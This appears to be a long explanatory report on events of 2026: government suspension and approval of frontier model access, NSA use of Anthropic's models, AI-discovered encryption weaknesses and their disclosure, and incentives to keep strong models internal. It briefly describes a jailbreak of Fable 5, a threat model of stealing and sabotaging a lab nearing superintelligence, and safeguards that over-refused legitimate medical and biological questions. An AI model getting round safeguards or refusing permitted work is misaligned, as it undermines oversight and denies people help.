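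Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the security expert Alex Stamos, who had reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable 5, also found no risk that other public models didn't already pose.

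The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, so outsiders can't properly assess the government's case. Its caution is easier to understand if officials had just watched a model from the same family find security flaws in classified systems within hours. They may have thought that even a narrow way around the safeguards was too risky.

The order also cut government users off from the model. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements. The official who spoke to Joshi said the NSA's red teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, also lost access. Anthropic left its other models running, so the institute may still have had Mythos Preview. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's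 Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that the cut-off surprised allied governments.

On 26 June, the administration let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The administration lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a fragile truce.

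| Period in 2026 | Selected organisations | NSA | UK AI Security Institute | General public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April to 8 June | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, by 19 April at the latest | Mythos Preview | No Mythos-class model from Anthropic |
| 9 to 12 June | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, in at least parts of the agency | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
| 12 to 26 June | Neither new model | Parts cut off; older versions perhaps still in use | Neither new model | Neither new model |
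| 26 to 30 June | Mythos 5, for a small group | Unclear | Unclear | Neither new model |
| From 1 July | Mythos 5 | Unclear | Unclear | Fable 5 |

In the last days of June, selected organisations had regained access to the stronger model, while the public was still waiting for the safer one. The government decided who got access first, a choice Anthropic had made itself when it released its strongest model to selected users in April.

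### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model, but only for a small group of customers. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. According to O'Brien, there were roughly 20 approved customers, none of whom OpenAI had named.

OpenAI described the arrangement mildly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. O'Brien reports that customers needed the administration's approval, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, also describes the government approving access customer by customer. Sharing a list is quite different from needing approval, since a company that only shares a list can still sell to whomever it likes.

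OpenAI complied with the request but objected to it becoming the "long-term default". The company expected to release the model more widely within weeks and was working with officials on a repeatable process for later models, Fortune (2026) reports. Executive Order 14409, signed earlier in June, had described pre-release review as voluntary, and the review framework wasn't finished. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had co-written an AI bill, complained that appointees were choosing who got the newest model without any law, process or oversight.

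Her complaint has some merit whatever one thinks of the security risk. With Sol, about 20 organisations got early access to a new frontier model and the public didn't know which ones, whereas outsiders at least knew the names of Glasswing's main partners.

### A gatekeeper that needed the companies

In these episodes, the government had a lot of power over access to models that others had built. It could get a model withdrawn worldwide in an evening and persuade a company to launch a product for 20 customers instead of millions. But when Mythos 5 went offline, parts of the NSA also lost access to it.

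The agencies' dependence was clearest in their shortage of chips. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that they didn't have enough of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the newest versions of ChatGPT require. The shortage made it harder for the CIA and the NSA to test or use those versions on their classified networks, which run mainly on Amazon's cloud. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion, which still needed the consent of Congress, and was moving $800 million from elsewhere to buy capacity sooner. Putting chips in an ordinary data centre wouldn't solve the problem, because classified networks need physically separate buildings with stricter security.

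So in May 2026 the NSA was ahead of the public with Anthropic's model, but on its classified networks it was probably behind the public with OpenAI's. Secrecy slowed the agencies' access to OpenAI's models, because analysts had to wait for someone to build the right kind of data centre, while ordinary subscribers could use a new version of ChatGPT as soon as it came out.

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using Anthropic's Mythos model in the meantime, despite the Pentagon's designation. Officials were also finishing a classified contract that would keep the model away from Americans' data. The contract did not contain the "any lawful use" language that Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over. Anthropic therefore had enough leverage to keep a condition that mattered to it, although the condition added little to the NSA's existing limits, because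 the law already restricts the agency's collection of information on Americans.

### Does any government have a stronger model of its own?

A government that had secretly built a better model wouldn't announce it, so the lack of an announcement is very weak evidence that no such model exists. A lack of other evidence counts against a secret model only if it would probably have left traces that outsiders could find.

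If the US government had a stronger model of its own, word of it probably would have leaked. The press learned of the NSA's use of Mythos within two weeks of the model's announcement, of the engineers at the agency's offices within two months, and of a secret budget request before Congress had voted on it. The NSA would also have had little reason to bring in engineers from a company that its parent department had blacklisted if it had a stronger model. And agencies that struggled to run the newest ChatGPT on their classified networks are unlikely to have trained something better on them.

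The Defense Department also uses commercial AI for everyday work. In December 2025, it launched GenAI.mil, a chatbot service that runs a commercial model on secure servers and attracted more than a million users (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). The service handles only unclassified work. For classified work, the department had relied largely on Claude, through a 2024 arrangement with Amazon and the data company Palantir.

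German also explains how agencies use a commercial model on secrets without training it on them. When an analyst asks a question, the system searches a secure library of documents that the analyst has clearance to read. It passes the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer, and many systems then erase the exchange. The result may be far more useful to a spy than the public version, but the underlying model is no more intelligent. Classified use of this kind can hide what a model is doing without creating a more capable one. (Training models on secret data, which the Pentagon was reportedly discussing, would be a bigger step.)

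A tightly sealed American programme could still exist despite this evidence. Officials who handle Anthropic's contracts might know nothing about it, and a project that everyone involved supported would leak less than one caught up in a feud between the Pentagon and the White House. A classified project inside a company's own data centres, using the company's staff and chips, would be the hardest to detect. A shortage at the NSA is not evidence for or against such a project. On the evidence from 2026, a separate government model stronger than the companies' seems unlikely, but secret government work on a company's model is quite plausible and, in the NSA's case, documented.

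Britain's position was weaker still. Its institute had early access to some of the world's best models by arrangement with the companies, but it lost access to the newest ones overnight because of a decision in Washington. A government with a comparable model of its own would have lost much less, which suggests that Britain didn't have one but doesn't prove it.

The available evidence on China concerns companies. In the spring, Axios described Chinese labs as racing to catch up with Mythos, and the US barred exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Both facts make it less likely that a Chinese agency had a model ahead of the American frontier, but they are little help in judging whether one had a model ahead of China's own public ones. The details about the US came from officials who spoke to reporters, a lawsuit, a Senate hearing and companies willing to criticise the government in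 public. Foreign reporters have far fewer such sources in China. A Chinese agency could have had early access to a lab's best model for months without anyone abroad finding out, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence that none did.

### What the agencies used it for

Much of the documented use was valuable security work. When Mythos finds a 27-year-old flaw and the developers fix it, everyone who runs that software is safer. An NSA team that finds holes in its own networks can close them before a foreign intelligence service gets in. The Departments of Energy and the Treasury wanted the model to help protect the electric grid and the financial system. Intelligence agencies also use language models to find intercepted messages that their analysts have overlooked.

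Some uses are more troubling. A model that can find flaws to repair can also find flaws to attack, so the reports of offensive planning matter. The military has built language models into Maven, a system that helps staff choose battlefield targets, and the Pentagon has not explained precisely how it used AI to find targets in Iran. A model far short of superintelligence can do serious harm in such a role.

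Mythos Preview was far from superintelligent. According to Anthropic, the most skilled humans could still match or beat it at hacking, where it was most impressive. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". Outside hacking, Fable 5 failed Epoch AI's research test.

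All of this applies to the models of spring and early summer. If agencies also had early access to the stronger unreleased models of the autumn, their head start by the end of the year could have extended well beyond hacking.

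## What happened when unreleased models found weaknesses in encryption?

During 2026, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, which told the public on 2 December, probably some months after it found out. By 8 December, neither the companies nor the government had named the algorithms. This is the closest real case to a consequential AI result that companies and officials knew about before the public did.

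Public-key cryptography lets two strangers set up a private connection, or check each other's signatures, without first sharing a secret. It uses calculations that are easy to do but very hard to undo without a key. In RSA, one of the two main older systems, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and the other main system, elliptic-curve cryptography, so cryptographers have built post-quantum cryptography on mathematical problems that such a machine should not be able to solve.

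People have found only a handful of problems suitable for encryption, and there was still plenty for AI to discover about them. The researcher who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering pointed out in July that too few people had studied even the older ones, such as RSA, to be sure that no better attack exists.

### July: attacks that Anthropic published

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its staff found with Claude Mythos Preview. The model was still open only to selected organisations when Anthropic published the attacks on 28 July.

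One attack weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The US standards agency NIST was considering HAWK as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in the grid that nobody had exploited, which leaves an attacker far fewer possibilities to search. For the small version, HAWK-256, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but it would also remove much of HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

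The other attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once both sides share a key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds. Against seven rounds, the model's attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. It is still impractical, because the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. Cryptography Engineering called the HAWK result very meaningful and the AES result a modest improvement on work from 2013.

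Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave the US government and industry partners advance copies. It then released full papers, code that runs the HAWK attack, and a record of the model's reasoning about AES, so that other people could check the work. This mattered because checking had become the slow part. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

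Publishing was fairly easy to justify because neither attack threatened a system in use. Anthropic ended its post by asking what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world effects.

### How long the later findings stayed private

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies date the discoveries only to "recent months". They say they reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

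The companies are withholding the exact dates, but outsiders can narrow them down. In July, Anthropic wrote that the HAWK and AES attacks were the strongest it had found. If that was right, its more serious discovery came after 28 July, and the public heard of it at most 18 weeks later. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration and the companies had been discussing the problem privately since the summer and that the secret "held for months". If the talks already concerned these weaknesses, the public waited at least ten weeks to hear of them. OpenAI's discovery could be older, since Anthropic's July statement covered only its own work.

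### The week of the announcements

On 30 November, Anthropic published separate research on lattices, which underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. It described a theoretical quantum attack with no practical consequences for current systems. Two days later, the government issued its warning about the private findings, and reporters could not tell whether the warning referred to the lattice research, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

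US agencies issued two warnings that described the threat differently. In a statement on the NSA website, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that "American SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. In a separate notice, the NSA described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" and told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

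Both can be true, because a threat can be significant without being immediate, and the NSA was describing the threat in combination with advances in quantum computing. The agency also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Some of that data may still be sensitive in 2030, even if nobody can read it before then.

On the same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, urged everyone to switch as soon as possible. Cloudflare carries a large share of web traffic. According to Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026), its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not give all the details yet. So at least one company besides the discoverers had heard something before the public did.

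Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". His confirmation has some value as a second expert opinion, although the centre depended on the Americans for its information.

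Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged on 5 December that the government had been referring to their findings.

| Subject | Disclosed by 8 December | Withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms | Some that are in current use; NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | Their names |
| Nature of the flaws | They lie in the mathematics and have always existed | What they are, and how much they weaken the encryption |
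| Methods | Researchers found the flaws while testing unreleased models | How they found them, and which models they used |
| Dates | "In recent months" | Exact dates of the discoveries |
| Danger | No immediate threat to the public | The computing power an attack would take |

The public clues point to RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography or both. Prince advised people to assume that anything using either could be at risk. But the NSA suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot switch yet, which would be odd advice if RSA were completely broken. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays that the companies had not broken RSA with the common 2,048-bit keys. VandeHei writes that they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The most likely explanation, though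 only a guess, is a method of attack that needs much less computing power than experts had thought, but still a very large amount. Only people with access to the findings can check this.

### Bitcoin

Bitcoin's owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so a practical attack on those signatures could let a thief spend other people's coins. Nobody had said whether the findings affected these signatures. On 3 December, the price fell about 13% and touched $50,926, its lowest since August 2024, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). An analyst at the investment firm CoinShares attributed the selling "in significant part" to fears about cryptography. By early on 5 December, the price was below $41,000, about half its level of 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop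 since at least 2022* (2026). The joint statement later that day prompted a small rally, which was over by mid-afternoon.

The warning can't explain the whole fall. The reported figures imply a price of about $82,000 on 4 November and a little under $59,000 just before the drop on 3 December, so more than half of the month's loss came before that drop. Traders had other reasons to sell. The National's *Bitcoin hits 34-month low after AI encryption call* (2026) mentions a recent $6.3 billion breach at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and Scott's *Bitcoin Hits a Two-Year Low as the Fed Turns Hawkish Again* (2026) also points to the US central bank. Rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher were also circulating online, though it is unclear how much they affected the price.

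Even so, a few vague sentences from the government probably helped to wipe out a large part of Bitcoin's value within three days. Someone who had known in November that the statement was coming could have sold before the price fell.

### Did the NSA ask the companies to stop?

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary, the NSA made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

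VandeHei gives a similar but broader account, based on a week of conversations in Washington and San Francisco. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

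Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They defended the research by arguing that testing models before release gives defenders time and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries. This defense reads like a response to someone who had asked them to slow down, though it could equally be a response to the press coverage.

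On 8 December, the NSA replied that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026), but it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). A pause in one line of research would hardly slow AI as a whole, so the NSA's reply is compatible with the reports of such a request.

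The NSA probably made such a request, since two news organisations reported one and the agency did not deny it when it had a good opportunity to. There is much less evidence about how the companies responded. If they accepted the terms the Times described, even fewer people would learn of the next discovery, and the NSA would be among the first to know.

### Why the agencies wrote "SI"

A reader of the 2 December statement could easily think the government had announced superintelligence. The agencies wrote that recent advances in "Super Intelligence (SI)" were bringing the fastest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution, and called Anthropic and OpenAI "SI companies".

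In late September, President Trump directed the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new term. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so it includes spam filters.

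The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A stricter definition might make the label informative. Under the September definition, an agency that writes "SI" is no more likely to be describing a superintelligent system than one that writes "AI".

The findings don't show that a model passed the threshold either, because finding weaknesses in cryptography is only one specialised skill. In July, Cryptography Engineering described the models as going abruptly from helpful to clueless when a research problem got hard enough, although the level of difficulty at which this happened kept rising. The unreleased models of the autumn were presumably better.

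The label does make a quiet transition harder to spot. If a company told the government that it had a superintelligent system, officials could truthfully announce it in the same words they now use for chatbots, and most people would not notice.

### Why it came out

The government needed other organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which means replacing software, and sometimes hardware, in banks, hospitals, phone networks and military suppliers. Most of these organisations had planned to take years, and an executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish. Officials could hardly ask everyone to hurry without hinting at the reason. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

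Defenders needed to know that the problem was urgent but did not need to know how the attack worked, so the government could warn them while keeping the details secret. Similarly, a future government could tell people that a powerful system exists and what to do about it, while hiding almost everything else.

Outsiders such as banks had to replace their equipment before an enemy got the same model, which created pressure to disclose the encryption weaknesses. A developer whose model made AI research ten times faster would not face the same pressure, because keeping the model private would not leave banks exposed to a known flaw. The cryptography case is therefore good evidence that companies and officials can withhold an important result for a few months, but weak evidence that they would volunteer news of a superintelligent system.

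### Responsible disclosure or private control?

On a favourable interpretation, everyone behaved much as security researchers should. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw normally tells the people who can fix it, gives them time to do so, and then publishes. Anthropic did this with HAWK. No single owner can patch the later flaws, so the companies went to the government, which warned the public and pointed to an existing replacement. Publishing the methods in December would have helped attackers while much of the world was still using the old encryption. The companies also brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, a demanding deadline.

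Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts much of this. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, and welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. But she separates caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself, which she opposes. Cryptography is strong because many people have openly tried to break it, she argues, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest that *Fortune* disclosed.)

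The circumstances support Goldwasser's point about containment. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, and a third was reportedly making progress. A Chinese company with a good enough model could presumably do the same. A defender of the pause could reply that it only has to work for a while. If the strongest models are all American, a six-month delay could be long enough to protect the most important systems, and it would leave less for a spy to steal in the meantime. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how far behind the other developers are, which the NSA may know better than Goldwasser does.

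The companies' joint statement quoted Goldwasser's argument against slowing research but left out her praise of open inquiry and independent peer review, which is harder to reconcile with what they did. Outside cryptographers could run the HAWK attack themselves, but they can't examine the new weaknesses, propose a cheaper defence or check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping to develop such attacks, which will make it harder for outsiders to rediscover the flaws with those models.

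The Rupture Brief concludes that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming "the private holding" of two companies and the officials they consult. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The New Crypto Wars*, also warns against a permanent monopoly over discovery. The NSA's involvement makes this concern more serious. The agency protects American networks, but it also breaks codes, and a flaw that foreign governments don't know about is valuable to it. There is no public evidence that it has used these weaknesses to spy on anyone, though there probably wouldn't be any even if it had.

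So far, the favourable interpretation fits the events better, because the companies reported what they found and the government warned people. But neither has promised to publish the details or said when it might. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and American agencies have until 2035. If the companies wait until everyone has finished switching, the mathematics could stay private for almost nine years, unless someone else finds it first.

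## Why would a company or a government keep its strongest system to itself?

Publishing the cryptographic weaknesses would have helped attackers, which was reason enough to keep them private. A company with a model that speeds up AI research would have mostly commercial reasons to keep it internal, and a government would mainly want an advantage over its rivals. But both also gain from giving outsiders access. In late 2026, companies mostly compromised by selling good models and keeping their best ones to themselves for a while.

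### Research against sales

AI companies are short of chips, and a chip can't run an experiment while it is answering a customer's question. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes the computing capacity Anthropic has contracted from the capacity that is powered and online, and says delays can force the company to limit customers' use of its models.

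Stix and colleagues argue that a company can use its best systems to automate its scarcest resource, research talent. If it does so only internally, it speeds up its work in a "winner takes all" race while competitors and regulators see very little. Researchers seem to use a new model heavily when they get one. AI spending per researcher, apparently at OpenAI, accelerated sharply in late July 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that this was when employees got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

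A research advance can also make every chip a company owns more useful. Anthropic calls such advances compute multipliers. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company says that a fourfold multiplier lets it train a given model with 25 units of computing power instead of 100, and that rivals find these gains hard to replicate. For a company with a million chips, even a 10% improvement is equivalent to adding 100,000 more.

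Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus for stock-market investors that its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI builds better AI. Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

### When holding back pays

In an example with illustrative figures, a company has a million chips. It uses 600,000 to serve customers, who pay $5 per chip-hour, and 400,000 for research. If it moved 300,000 chips from customers to research for three months, or about 2,190 hours, it would have 1.75 times as many research chips but give up 300,000 × $5 × 2,190, or roughly $3.3 billion, in sales. The chips cost the same either way, so the move is worthwhile if the extra research is worth more to the company than the lost sales.

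In Cotra's square-root model of labour and computing power, a company with 1.75 times the chips and the same number of human researchers produces √1.75, or 1.32, times the output. Over three months, it gains about one extra month of progress. If AI systems running on the same chips do the research, the new chips supply labour as well as experiments, so output rises to 1.75 times and the company gains two and a quarter extra months.

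Holding back pays when

value of a month's progress > sales given up ÷ months gained

| Who does the research | Pace before and after the move | Ordinary months gained | Break-even value of a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans, in fixed numbers | 1 → 1.32 | 0.97 | $3.4 billion |
| AI systems | 1 → 1.75 | 2.25 | $1.5 billion |
| AI systems, already at five times the ordinary pace | 5 → 8.75 | 11.25 | $0.3 billion |

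The company's total sales are about $2.2 billion a month. With human researchers, a month of progress has to be worth more than a month and a half of those sales before the move pays. With AI researchers at five times the ordinary pace, it has to be worth only about four days of sales. (It might also be worth less by then. If rivals are moving just as fast, they cover an ordinary month's progress in six days.)

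Automation also changes how many chips the company would move. With human researchers, moving the other 300,000 chips gains only another 0.8 months, and the break-even value rises to $4.2 billion, so the company would probably keep some customers. With AI researchers, the second move gains as much as the first, so in this model a company that finds it worthwhile to move any chips should move all of them. Real research would reach limits sooner than in the model, because ideas get harder to find and, in the published tests, AI agents still chose poor research directions.

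The example leaves out the value of a month's progress, which nobody has a good way to measure. A month could be worth more than any plausible sales if the first company to build superintelligence wins everything, but very little if rivals soon catch up and customers can't tell the difference. Much of the disagreement about whether companies will keep their strongest systems to themselves comes from different estimates of this value.

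### Copying, theft and interference

Keeping a model private stops rivals from putting a huge number of questions to it and training their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Rivals also learn from seeing that something works. In *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, Parikh adds that a company wants its competitors to stop racing, and that evidence of an intelligence explosion could make them race harder.

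Theft is worse than copying because the thief gets the whole model. Parikh points out that a state that stole a system capable of driving an intelligence explosion could quickly catch up, if it had enough chips to run the system. A company that serves a model to millions of customers usually puts copies in many data centres, often ones that belong to other companies, while a model that only a few hundred employees use can stay in one well-guarded building.

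The risk of theft is a reason to guard a model, but a much weaker reason to hide what it can do. A company can secure a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and still publish its test scores. The argument for hiding the scores too is that thieves could use them to choose which company to target.

Companies may also want to avoid government intervention. Parikh expects some to hide their progress because they fear that public alarm about catastrophes or job losses would lead the government to slow them down or shut them down. Others may fear nationalisation. The government's interventions over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026 gave some grounds for such fears. GPT-5.6 launched publicly on 9 July, almost two weeks after its limited preview (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). A company that keeps a system internal has no launch for the government to delay. But this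 protects the company only partly, since the order on Fable 5 also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

### Too dangerous to sell

A model may also be unsafe to release. Once it is on sale, anyone can try to misuse it, and the developer can't undo any harm they do. Inside the company, the model has fewer users, and the developer can monitor all of them. Anthropic gave the risk of misuse as its reason for restricting Mythos Preview, and the same concern led to the staff debates about keeping future models internal.

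In August 2026, Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was not slowing development broadly. In its risk report, it also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

Safety and commercial advantage can both be reasons to withhold a model, so outsiders find it hard to tell which one drove the decision. Knowing how the company uses the model internally would help. A company that thinks customers would misuse a model can consistently keep using it for research, but if it distrusts the model itself, letting the model help build its successor is much harder to justify.

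### Selling the results

A company can keep its strongest model secret and still serve customers by selling weaker models, which cost less to run and need less security. The income can help pay for the stronger one. Parikh suggests that the company could also give limited access to a few industries where intellectual work is extremely profitable, such as quantitative finance, or enter those industries itself. A drug company can buy a molecule the model designed without querying the model, and rivals who study the molecule can't distil the model from it.

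With this approach, the company gives up only the extra that customers would have paid for its best model, which may be much less than the $3.3 billion in the example. The company also keeps its customers loyal. Anthropic had 54% of the market for coding tools sold to businesses, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), and its software is so deeply embedded in customers' systems that they don't leave just because another model is better.

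Customers had reasons to leave Anthropic in the autumn. Many disliked its public Opus models, and OpenAI's Astra impressed people, while Anthropic kept the stronger Model 2 inside the company. Mowshowitz describes this as a rough patch and calls the third quarter's growth disappointing, but Anthropic's revenue still rose 45% in those three months, to $16.8 billion, with Model 2 off the market. Releasing Model 2 might have brought in more, or it might have been too expensive to serve.

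### What a government gains

A superintelligent system could find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, read intercepted messages, design weapons and plan operations. Some of these advantages depend on the enemy not knowing about them. If a foreign government learns that an American model can break into one of its computer systems, the government can replace that system. A former intelligence operator told the security consultancy Gladstone AI that people call such technology dual-use to be polite, but "it'll be a weapon for all intents and purposes".

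Fear of rivals gives governments another motive for secrecy. Officials who think China is close behind will worry that any disclosure helps it by showing what is possible or what to steal. Military projects are also secret by default, as Parikh notes. Officials on a classified programme need permission to talk about it, so if AI research moved into such a programme, it would stay secret unless somebody decided to disclose it.

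Governments also have reasons to be open. A weapon can't deter rivals who don't know it exists. Allies are more likely to support a project they know something about, and taxpayers will eventually expect some benefit from it.

### Proposals for a national project

The idea of a government-led AI effort became prominent in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read manifesto that superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade and that the government would then want control of it. Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

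Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is based on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and special forces operators. Harris and Harris think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs, so the United States has no real lead. One researcher described a running joke that their own lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did.

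They also describe an asymmetry. American agencies don't legally spy on American companies, but Chinese ones do, so a breakthrough in California might help China's military before it helped America's. Security professionals they interviewed thought the following sequence was a real possibility:

1. An American lab gets noticeably close to superintelligence.
2. China sees this and steals what it needs to reproduce the work.
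3. China sabotages the lab's remaining development, in a way it can deny.
4. Chinese companies finish the system.

One kind of sabotage with a budget of $20,000 could put a multi-billion-dollar facility out of action for six months, they report, although fixing the weakness would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars.

Harris and Harris propose that the United States delay China's progress, secure its own research, and only then pursue a superintelligence it could control. They want new data centres in remote places, staffed by vetted contractors, and a counterintelligence team that carries out offensive operations from the start. The Department of Energy would probably oversee the project because it has experience with supercomputers, security and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Companies would do the technical work, because most of the specialists they consulted, including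 some inside government, thought officials would manage the project badly from day to day.

Companies would also provide most of the money. Harris and Harris estimated that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of all federal discretionary spending, and that a secure project would cost significantly more than that each year. They suggest that investors could earn returns from whatever the project could safely sell, while the government paid for security and oversight. This is the same compromise as the company's, except that the government would control what is held back.

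Much of this case depends on anonymous interviews, and the published version has long redactions, so readers can't check its most alarming claims. But some of what insiders told Gladstone AI has proved fairly accurate. In April 2025, many in Silicon Valley thought AI would be able to automate most software engineering in less than a year. By mid-2026, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, though writing code is only part of software engineering.

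Even if Harris and Harris are right about the spying, their argument is a better case for keeping methods and weights secret than for hiding the project's existence. They don't think the country could hide the project from China. They recommend as much transparency as possible about oversight, partly because other countries will have to choose sides. They also warn that a handful of people in control of a superintelligence would escape the usual checks on power.

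### Revenue and the stock market

Companies also have strong incentives to release their models, most obviously money. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to Forlini (2026), while Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. They count differently, but both totals are many times the company's annual revenue, and it can't pay for that much computing with models it doesn't sell.

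Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened 34% above the offer price and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. A listed company has to publish regular results and can't mislead investors about its risks. Its executives also have good reason to announce a much stronger model, because few announcements would raise the share price more.

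Commercial pressure had already loosened some restrictions. In September, with the listing approaching, Anthropic responded to complaints that Fable 5's safeguards hindered legitimate work. According to Axios, it said the updated model would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often.

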